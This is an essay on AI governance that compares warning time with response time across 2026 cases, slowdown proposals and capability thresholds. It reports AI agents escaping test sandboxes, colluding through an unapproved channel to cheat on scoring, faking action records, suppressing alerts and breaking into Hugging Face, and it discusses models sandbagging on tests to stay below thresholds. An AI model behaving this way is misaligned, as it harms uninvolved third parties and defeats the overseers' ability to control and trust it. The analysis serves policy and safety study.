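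The remedies also differ. Incident reports and audits help officials see a change sooner, but a reporting law would have made little difference to the EU's response to ChatGPT. Permits and emergency powers help officials act sooner, as would rules that trigger automatically at a given test result, but only if someone has the information. Liu also warns that an agency can look fast by responding quickly to the few cases it sees. If companies report only a tenth of their incidents, an average response time of one week for those reports is little evidence of how the other nine-tenths are handled.

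Liu's test of a substantive response is useful because it excludes public statements and preliminary consultations. A government has to change an enforceable obligation, open a formal review or deliver funded support. By this test, the UN's decision to start work on rules for autonomous weapons did not end the institutional lag, which has now lasted 13 years. But the test would also count the postponement of the EU's high-risk rules as a response, because it changed an enforceable obligation, even though it left people without the rules' protection for longer. Whether a response is adequate therefore has to be judged separately.

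### Old laws and deliberate delay

The pacing problem applies mainly to rules written for a particular technology. A law that imposes a general duty can cover systems that did not exist when the law was passed. EU data protection law does not mention chatbots, but Italy used it against one within months of the chatbot's release. Wallach and Marchant give the example of the US Federal Trade Commission, which has long had the power to act against unfair and deceptive business practices. In recent decades it has used this power against companies that break their public commitments. It could do the same to an AI company that published a safety plan and then ignored it, without a new AI law.

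Ordinary law on negligence, crime and contracts already applies to AI companies, but Bengio and colleagues doubt that it is enough. A victim may not be able to trace the harm to a particular design choice, partly because companies don't publish everything about how they manage risks. Responsibility may also be split among the company that trained the model, the one that built a product on it and the person who used it. Most lawsuits come after the harm, as California's suit against OpenAI over the July break-in did. Lawsuits may deter other companies, but they are a poor safeguard against harms that nobody could compensate.

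Ramzanali and Lenhart also object that relying on old laws makes every later change harder, like the shortcuts programmers take to ship software on time. For example, some proposals call for an AI industry body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA can set and enforce rules for its members because it rests on almost a century of securities law and a government agency supervises it. An AI body would lack that foundation. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency with broad powers, which would be slow to set up but could then respond faster, much as California's DMV did.

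Marchant prefers to begin with "soft law", such as industry standards and codes of conduct, because organisations can adopt and revise these quickly. The EU has done something similar. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested formal standards for general-purpose models and was instead pointing developers to the July 2025 code of practice. Soft law is hard to enforce, however. Marchant concedes in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* that it is hard to get companies to follow guidelines that reduce their profits. Wallach and Marchant suggest indirect pressure, for example from insurers that refuse to cover a company unless it follows a recognised code. An insurer can change its terms at the next renewal, but it will care most about losses it would have to pay for.

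Some delays come from political disagreement, which faster procedures would not remove. California's legislature passed an AI safety bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it and signed a milder one a year later. The state's procedures worked quickly both times, and the extra year came from the disagreement. In Brussels, companies lobbied to keep the models underlying products like ChatGPT out of the AI Act, which helped make the final weeks of negotiation difficult.

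Other delays protect something valuable. Reuel and Undheim note that stable laws let people know what is legal and plan accordingly, but they think legislators go too far when they leave a law unchanged for five or ten years. Verfassungsblog's article favours letting the Commission update parts of the AI Act on its own, but accepts that this sacrifices some democratic legitimacy. Parliament and the Council can still object to an update before it takes effect, which limits that loss but adds a little time.

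Delay also improved the AI Act. If the EU had passed the 2021 proposal within a year, the law would have had no chapter on general-purpose models when ChatGPT appeared. Reuel and Undheim think the law might then have been largely ineffective for such models, and that legislators could fix the gap only because they were still negotiating. The 2026 amendment suggests they could also have fixed it afterwards, perhaps within a year. Passing an imperfect law early and amending it often would shorten response time, but it would also give opponents more chances to weaken the law. For example, the amendment that banned nudification apps also postponed the high-risk rules.

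## Incidents of 2026 in which both sides can be dated

A law usually responds to many events, so its history rarely shows how much warning legislators had. Two events in 2026 have dates for both the warning and the response. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI began to contain them nine days after the break-in started. In September, engineers working with AI coding agents twice broke a record that helps show how long an encryption key has to be. Standards bodies had started phasing out the keys now at risk about 13 years earlier.

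### From the first signs to the lawsuit

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off some of the safeguards used in its products to see the models' full ability, and it ran them in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep software off the open internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through an unapproved channel, and about 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

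OpenAI gave most of the dates below in a technical report in August. Rescana, a security company, gave the date on which Hugging Face contained the attack, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* gives the date of METR's report.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the start of the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents | 60 before |
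| 26 May | Agents get round the limits on internet access, and an OpenAI team notices some of this around the same time | 46 before |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the hacking test, which they allow to continue | 14 before |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI takes the affected internal service offline | 6 before |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | 4 before |
| 11 July | The break-in at Hugging Face begins | 0 |
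| 13 July | Hugging Face contains it | 2 after |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it | 5 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and begins containment | 9 after |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part | 10 after |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model | 14 after |
| 26 August | METR publishes its investigation | 46 after |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 128 after |

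Warning time (W) depends on which sign counts as reliable. One odd message in May would have alarmed few people, but by 26 May agents were getting onto the internet in ways OpenAI had not allowed. The company had 46 days of warning counting from that date, or 14 counting from the alert of 27 June. Response time (R), measured from the same two dates to 20 July, was 55 or 23 days. Choosing the earlier date lengthens W and R equally, so the response was nine days late either way.

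OpenAI lost most of that time at the assessment stage. On 27 June the alert worked, and staff traced the activity to agents that were using an internal service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp how significant the messages were at the time, and that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

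Acting quickly did not keep the agents contained either. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, the day of the alert, and by the next day it had blocked the flaws the agents had used. It restarted the tests on 7 July. About a day later, early on 8 July, the agents got back onto the internet through a different flaw. OpenAI might have prevented the break-in by waiting to restart until someone had explained why the agents had been cooperating, though this would have delayed its research somewhat.

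The agents reached Hugging Face's systems three days later. They went from obtaining the first internal data to running their own commands on its servers in less than 12 hours, which was too fast for a daily review of alerts.

Hugging Face contained the attack a week before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. It found that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but saw no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts. It did not know whose agents were responsible. For several days each company had evidence that the other needed. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents only after it found stolen credentials in its own investigation and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them.

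### Whether earlier tests had given warning

Testers already had evidence that models could carry out long attacks. In its disclosure of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) cited a UK AISI evaluation showing that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to sustain complex hacking operations. OpenAI wrote that the break-in implied these abilities carry over to real systems. The hacking test was also public. Willison (2026) dates the paper that introduced it to 11 May, two months before the break-in, and the paper's title asks whether AI agents can turn security flaws into "real attacks".

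There was also evidence that agents would break out of their tests. The Decoder reports that METR had recently documented dozens of similar incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic had described agents escaping from sandboxes to cheat on tasks. Anyone who combined the two kinds of evidence could have expected a capable model to escape from a test and attack something outside it. They could not have predicted the target or the date, but OpenAI didn't need to know either to pause a test in which agents were already attacking its own systems.

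Ordinary pre-deployment evaluation would probably have missed the danger, even with longer testing windows, because outside testers mostly receive models that a company plans to release, and this one was an internal prototype. Testing the released version of a model could also have been misleading. OpenAI later measured how often its models attacked infrastructure during the same hacking test and found that the software and instructions used in ChatGPT could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. Those at risk from the version without these protections included Hugging Face, which had no part in the test.

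### Which responses prevented a repeat

Hugging Face's containment ended the attack on its own systems. OpenAI's agents were still breaking into parts of the company's network on 19 July, so OpenAI's shutdown was necessary too. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all use of the research model, which it encrypted and locked away. It found one more version of a related model running on 29 July. These measures prevented the same model from doing this again but could not stop a later model from behaving similarly.

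OpenAI's longer-term changes were meant to do that. They include tighter network limits and automatic monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If staff can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI calculates that if this monitoring had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That would have left ample time for a one-hour response.

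That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI made it after learning exactly what to look for. Agents may also interfere with the monitoring. Greenblatt reports that in July agents tried to disguise their cheating in the records of their actions, although the false records investigators saw were easy to spot. More seriously, OpenAI reported in early October that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The July changes had therefore not solved the wider problem of keeping agents under control.

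METR's researchers spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid, studying how the agents behaved and why. They did not fix the problem or assign blame, and the agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards and its planned fixes. The findings can help other developers recognise this kind of cooperation between agents early, but the investigation did not include an outside check of whether OpenAI's fixes would work.

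Government acted last. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating after the attack, which he calls "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The suit relies on the state's existing laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. California had acted against Waymo within a week, but it could not move that fast against OpenAI, which needs no permit to test a model.

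So far the suit has mainly assigned blame. It could still help prevent a repeat if a judge orders OpenAI to change its practices, but that may take a year or more. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits and pay civil penalties. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) gives the penalty as $2,500 per violation. Eighty violations would cost OpenAI $200,000, which would hardly deter a company of its size, though a court could count many more violations.

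According to the suit, OpenAI told Bonta's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Bonta accuses the company of ignoring obvious signs of escape before the attack and of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. OpenAI replies that it has published detailed findings and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has identified.

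### Two encryption records in 16 days

An RSA key contains a large number made by multiplying two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can read messages meant for the key's owner or forge the owner's signature. The RSA challenge numbers have the same form as the numbers in real keys, though they protect nothing, so factoring one shows that keys of that length are no longer safe.

| Date | Largest challenge number factored |
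|---|---|
| 1999 | 512 bits |
| 2005 | 663 bits |
| 2009 | 768 bits |
| February 2020 | 829 bits |
| 3 September 2026 | 862 bits |
| 19 September 2026 | 896 bits |

*50286...78379 (130-digits)* (Gudipati, 2026) credits the 862-bit result to Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition. Weis announced the 896-bit result in *RSA-896* (2026). *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Lu used Cognition's Devin agent and that Weis, who works at Anthropic, used Claude.

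The AI agents mainly contributed engineering. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) explains that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on GPUs, the chips that also train AI models. Factoring the 896-bit number then took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work one GPU would do in 30 years. The 2020 record had used tens of thousands of machines over a few months, according to *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020).

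The jump looks less abrupt over a longer period. The record rose by about 26 bits a year from 1999 to 2009, 6 bits a year from then until 2020, and 10 bits a year from 2020 to September 2026. It changes only when somebody puts in the effort and computing time to break it, so it can stand still for years while the ability to beat it grows. In Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, one of the people who set the 2020 record said that the 862-bit number should take only about three times as much computation. An institution that watched only the record would have had no warning for six years and then two warnings within 16 days.

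### A margin set 13 years earlier

The next standard key length above the record is 1024 bits. By the usual formula for the best known method, factoring a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one. If Weis's approach scaled at the same rate, it would need about 900 GPU-years, or roughly a month on 10,000 GPUs. Weis considers 1024-bit keys vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of GPUs. In November, Google DeepMind's agents made such attacks cheaper still, according to *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026).

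This would have been an emergency in 2009, when 1024-bit keys were in wide use, as Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored* noted at the time. The team that set the 768-bit record that year warned people before anyone had broken a longer key. It extrapolated from past records, estimated that 1024-bit keys could become similarly vulnerable within a decade, and urged people to adopt longer ones, as ScienceBlog's *New record in the area of prime number decomposition* reports.

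NIST, the US standards body, has discouraged 1024-bit keys since 2013, according to besthub.dev's *Self‑Built QPU Stack Claims to Factor RSA‑1024*. McPherrin (2026), in *I’ve factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, writes that the certificate system browsers use to check a website's identity dropped them more than a decade ago, and RSA keys now normally have at least 2048 bits. The 2009 forecast was too pessimistic, since nobody had publicly factored a 1024-bit key by the start of December 2026. But the September records did little harm because institutions had acted on the forecast early.

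Replacing today's keys with ones that can resist quantum computers takes years, so starting in September 2026 would have been far too late. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* describes a draft NIST plan under which vulnerable systems, including those with 2048-bit RSA keys, would be discouraged after 2030 and banned after 2035. Signature keys are especially hard to replace because they tend to stay in use longer.

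Even 13 years has not been enough for everyone. According to besthub.dev, many older systems still use 1024-bit keys, so the standard does not protect them. A margin therefore depends on how quickly the slowest users act, as well as on when a standards body decides.

Longer keys also protect only against attackers with more computing power or better software. *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that factoring a 2048-bit key is about 35 billion times as hard as factoring the 896-bit number. Even if attackers' computing power grew tenfold every year, they would need more than ten years to close that gap, though a mathematical shortcut could close it much sooner.

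On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not identify the affected systems and do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government first, and on 2 December the government called for a faster move to the new cryptographic standards. Both companies now plan to finish replacing their own cryptography in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

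So an organisation can respond much faster when it has money, skilled staff and a strong reason to hurry. Having experts ready in advance also helps. On 16 November Anthropic shared separate results about the mathematics behind some of the new standards with members of a standing group of cryptographers. The group responded in two weeks with CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). It advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards, because the new attack is nowhere near practical, and to build systems in which they can quickly replace one scheme with another.

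The success with 1024-bit keys is difficult to copy in AI testing. Cryptographers could set a margin in 2013 because they had a formula for how much harder a longer key is to break. A company can add more barriers between its agents and the internet, but nobody has a formula for how many generations of models those barriers will contain.

### What two cases can support

Case reports are good evidence about how a response fails or succeeds, because one well-documented example is enough to show that something can happen. OpenAI's timeline shows that a company can detect a problem, act within a day and still be late because it misjudged what it had found. The RSA records show that adopting a standard early can make a sudden gain in capability much less harmful.

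These cases can't show how warning time usually compares with response time. The Hugging Face case became famous because harm occurred before OpenAI contained its agents. Any incident chosen for that reason will have a response time longer than its warning time, whichever event is counted as the first sign. Timely responses attract less attention because no harm follows. People noticed the RSA results because they set records, and that case would look very different if the web still relied on 1024-bit keys.

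Even if the two cases were a random sample, one late response out of two would be consistent with institutions being late anywhere from about 1% to 99% of the time. The 80 or more losses of control in California's suit can't be added to the sample, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much warning came before each one or how close it came to harming anyone.

Hindsight also makes the first sign look clearer than it was. Security teams receive many alerts that turn out to be harmless, and stopping work for each one would be expensive. Judging the decision of 27 June fairly requires knowing how often similar alerts had been harmless. METR wants AI companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and to have independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones. If the logs also covered false alarms and problems that staff stopped in time, researchers could begin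 to measure how often a warning leaves enough time to respond.

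## What slowing development or preparing early would change

Slower development would lengthen warning time (W) and better preparation would shorten response time (R), so either could help if warnings keep coming too late. Most proposals do some of both. Anthropic slowed part of its own work in November 2026, which provides a real case to examine.

### What Anthropic decided

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the explanation that Anthropic wanted to align the model better and to protect its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend the delay if progress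 by January is unsatisfactory, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after it has a new frontier model, it will not use that model for research that makes future models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a speed limit of this kind in US law to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He suggests starting with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. The Straits Times sees Anthropic's shorter wait as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals.

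### How six weeks becomes three days

The AI Futures Project used its model of AI takeoff to estimate the effect of both measures. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

That is about 6% of the delay. The effect is so small because Anthropic postponed one training run but did not stop its research. Staff can keep testing new methods on smaller models, so a run that starts in January should produce a better model than it would have in November, making up for most of the delay.

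The two numbers also measure delays to different events. Anthropic's security staff gain the full six weeks to prepare, because nobody can steal the new model's weights until they exist. A regulator worried about AI that can automate research gains only a few days.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same takeoff model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence. A 14-day wait is shorter than the training delay but has a larger effect, because it would apply to every new model.

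| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60–90-day wait | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
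| 60–90-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |

While researchers wait to use a new model, they carry on with the best one already in use, which Gould and Bostock note is only slightly behind. If research with the older model goes 90% as fast as it would with the new one, a 60-day wait loses six days of progress. These losses add up over successive models, and each one grows as progress speeds up, because a 60-day-old model is then further behind.

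Lifland calls the assumptions behind the longer wait generous. The rule would have to start in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement. The figures are also medians of wide ranges, and the model is sensitive to guesses about how AI research works. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant in which AI gets better much more slowly at judging whether a measured improvement has real value. AI that can do nearly all white-collar work then arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027, a 20-month shift that is larger than the effect of any measure in the table. The estimates are therefore more useful for comparing measures than for predicting how long a regulator has.

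Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It may well be substantial commercially, since launching a product that late loses six weeks of sales. But if the AI Futures estimate is right, Anthropic gave up only a few days of its lead in capability.

Outsiders also can't tell how much Anthropic slowed down. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that an insider would probably expose such a trick. When Anthropic made earlier, temporary changes to its pace, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not one-off decisions.

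### Measures that would buy a year

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers had to slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. A 60-day wait would provide about four months.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of computing power that a company may spend on making its models more capable. Companies would report how they use their computing power, and independent auditors would check the reports. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. In their example of a company's report, 64% of computing power goes to making models more capable, so the cap would cut that share by about three-quarters.

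Auditors might struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, because much work contributes to both. To address this, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes requiring companies to spend a minimum share on safety research and publish nearly all the code and results. This would discourage companies from using that share to make their models more capable, because they would pay the full cost and their competitors would get the benefit.

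Another option in the same proposal is a much longer wait, under which companies could only use models at least nine months old for AI research. Customers would then get new models before the company's researchers could use them to build better ones, whereas now staff often have the strongest models for months before anyone else. The wait would give the public longer to adapt before the next advance, but releasing a model with dangerous hacking skills early would also make those skills available to more people.

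elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, think that a cap on computing power is about as good as a long wait or slightly better, and that a combination would be best. A cap slows research immediately. A wait has its main effect later, when new models would speed up research the most.

### Using the time

A delay helps only if someone uses it to prepare. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 staff to safety work. The Straits Times adds that the company found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That count doesn't show how many were serious. Still, this kind of preparation can shorten R even if the delay adds almost nothing to W.

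Companies could also do more safety work without slowing down. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. If the company moves computing power from customers to safety research early, new capabilities arrive on the same dates but with less risk. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on how risky full-speed development is assumed to be. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point.

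In Gan's model, money and computers can replace much of the extra time a slowdown would provide. Lifland disagrees and thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. The disagreement is partly about whether researchers can speed up safety work by adding computers, or whether that work depends on experiments and ideas that take time regardless. Even in Gan's model, a company that starts with a 75% risk of catastrophe has about a 50% risk after the extra safety work.

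### Whether going first only cedes ground

A company that slows down alone may let a less careful one take the lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the companies might be better off if everyone slowed down, but each gains by carrying on, whatever the others do. A report summarised by Fudan University reached the same conclusion and therefore proposed a joint pause by the leading laboratories of several countries, with checks that each had stopped.

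The AI Futures estimate is a partial answer to the objection for small steps like Anthropic's, since a company that loses a few days gives rivals little advantage. OpenAI had also shelved a model that autumn. The objection is more serious for measures strong enough to gain a year.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States can take such measures without falling behind China because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI. As AI does more of the research, that advantage will increasingly speed up progress. If American companies spent 15% of their computing power on capabilities research and Chinese companies spent 64%, the American total would still be about twice the Chinese one. But if three American companies split that total equally and China pooled its resources, each American company would have less than China. Parrack considers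 this possibility and the chance that export controls on chips fail.

Slowing American AI development could also slow China down. The AI Futures Project says Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. This could help for a year or so. But Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so if Lifland is right that making AI safe takes many years, the two countries would have to agree to slow down together.

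### Building the tools before they are needed

Such an agreement needs ways to check that everyone is keeping to it, and these take time to build. In late July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to the AI Futures Project, the letter asked the US government to back international work on technical tools and forms of governance that could control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories wanted to have the means to slow down ready in advance, whether or not anyone used them immediately.

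OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face earlier that month. Axios reports that Sam Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and that development might have to slow to give society time to adapt.

The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the main criticisms of the letter. Critics suspected the companies of seeking rules that would shut out competitors, called the letter naive about China, and asked why the industry wanted Washington to stop work it could stop itself. The prisoner's dilemma is at least a partial answer to the last criticism. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary on the letter, adds that if nobody lays the groundwork early, countries and companies will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

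Companies can begin the technical part of the groundwork alone. Lifland sees Anthropic's 14-day wait partly as practice. Staff will have to decide which models the rule covers and which tasks count as capabilities research, and a bad definition is easier to discover during a two-week experiment than after a government has made it binding on everyone.

The US government may need years to establish the legal basis for a slowdown. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could require companies to slow down with little setup time. A commenter on its post replies that no existing law clearly allows this, and estimates that a new law and the rules under it would take four to six years. Another answers that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. A third recommends drafting an AI bill now, so that it is ready when the next incident creates political momentum, as the collapse of the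 energy company Enron did for a major law on corporate accounts. A finished draft would save time whichever estimate is right. Starting early would also allow for the slowness of political institutions, which Amodei compares in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree.

### Rules that take effect automatically

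Governments and companies can also decide in advance what must happen once a model has a particular capability, so that they don't have to start the debate from scratch after a worrying test result. In the hypothetical 24-month response described earlier, this would save up to nine months.

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, asked AI companies to make "if-then" commitments, naming the safety measures they would take if their models were found to have particular dangerous abilities. A revised version in 2024 also asked governments for requirements that would tighten automatically as AI passed certain milestones and relax if progress slowed. These requirements would adjust without a new law if forecasts of the speed of AI progress were wrong.

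Similarly, the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk once its training compute reaches a stated amount, although compute is an increasingly poor guide to capability. Amodei now wants the government to go further and block "the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security have improved to match (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

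Lifland prefers caps on computing power to thresholds like these. An auditor can measure how many chips a project uses but has to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. In their earlier proposal, Lifland's colleagues hoped regulators could eventually limit the risk itself, for example to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. They compared this with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. They also warned that companies would press assessors to report low risks.

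Companies could also game capability tests. A developer might train a model to do badly on tests of its research skills so that it stays below the threshold. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect this by training the model further on research tasks and looking through the company's records. But auditors would need access to the model and the records, which companies now grant voluntarily. A commenter on the AI Futures Project post observes that a company can withdraw its cooperation just when an audit might restrict its training. Bank examiners, by contrast, have a legal right to enter banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that they are effective only because the government can punish the bank.

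### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's rule for AI-accelerated research shows how hard it can be to tell whether a threshold has been reached. The March 2025 version of its safety policy set the threshold at two years of progress in one year, measured against the average pace from 2018 to 2024. Crossing it would have required protection strong enough to stop governments from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic also expected to have to make a positive case that the risks were acceptable.

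Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might imminently meet its threshold. Cotra thinks METR's evidence shows that the company has already crossed it. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, is compatible with both views. A rule that took effect when the top of the interval passed 2 would already be in force. If the rule instead waited for the bottom to pass 2, research might have been moving at twice the old pace for many months by the time it took effect.

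The rule's wording matters as much as the measurement, because someone has to decide which earlier period to compare against and whether improvements from hiring count. METR compared recent progress with March 2024 to October 2025, not with 2018 to 2024. If its guess about AI's share of the increase is right, AI alone had raised the pace to only about 1.7 times its earlier level.

At present, Anthropic writes the threshold, holds most of the evidence and judges whether it has crossed the threshold. METR can disagree in public but can't make Anthropic do anything. Anthropic can also rewrite the rule. When it revised its policy in February 2026, it dropped an earlier promise not to train more capable models until adequate safeguards were in place. Amodei presented November's training delay as voluntary rather than required by the threshold.

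A rule that takes effect automatically at a capability threshold saves time only if the people who wrote it have also settled how to measure the capability, how much uncertainty to accept and who makes the final judgment. If the company makes that judgment, a dispute over whether to act can become a dispute over whether the threshold has been crossed. A law could give the decision to an independent agency instead. Amodei supports giving government the power to block dangerous models through a defined process that would limit arbitrary decisions.

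### Deciding too early or too late

Anyone who sets a threshold in advance knows little about the models it will cover. This is one side of the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The other side is that by the time a technology's harms are clear, people have built businesses and habits around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

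One proposal to slow AI research is a nine-month wait after training. A commenter on the AI Futures Project post asks when training ends, since developers keep adjusting a model after its main run. If legislators write a definition into law now, it might exempt the models that matter most.

Waiting can also make a rule more disruptive. A rule in 2023 that kept new models out of AI research would have disrupted little, because those models contributed little to it. Anthropic now relies on Claude for most of its code. It also has public shareholders since its stock market debut in November, which Ortutay says raised $81 billion. In September, Karpf noted that Amodei's worries about AI had not led Anthropic to delay the share sale.

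Collingridge favored decisions that are easy to correct. annawang's proposal for a waiting period before internal use follows this approach. The wait would start at 10 days and could lengthen as testers learned which problems take longer to find. In an emergency, an auditor could let a company use one named model early, for instance to counter another model that was already causing damage. The legislature or standards body would then have to confirm or cancel the exemption.

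The same proposal addresses the worry that early rules will burden harmless uses. It would exempt models below a minimum capability level, and the wait would apply only to models substantially more capable than the last model that completed it. A hospital that used an existing model to read scans would not be affected.

Rules that are easy to correct are also easy to weaken, as when the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk systems. One protection is to rely on more than one rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that a federal AI law should let states go further in most areas, and that companies that comply should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. If Congress set a threshold too high, a state could still set a lower one.
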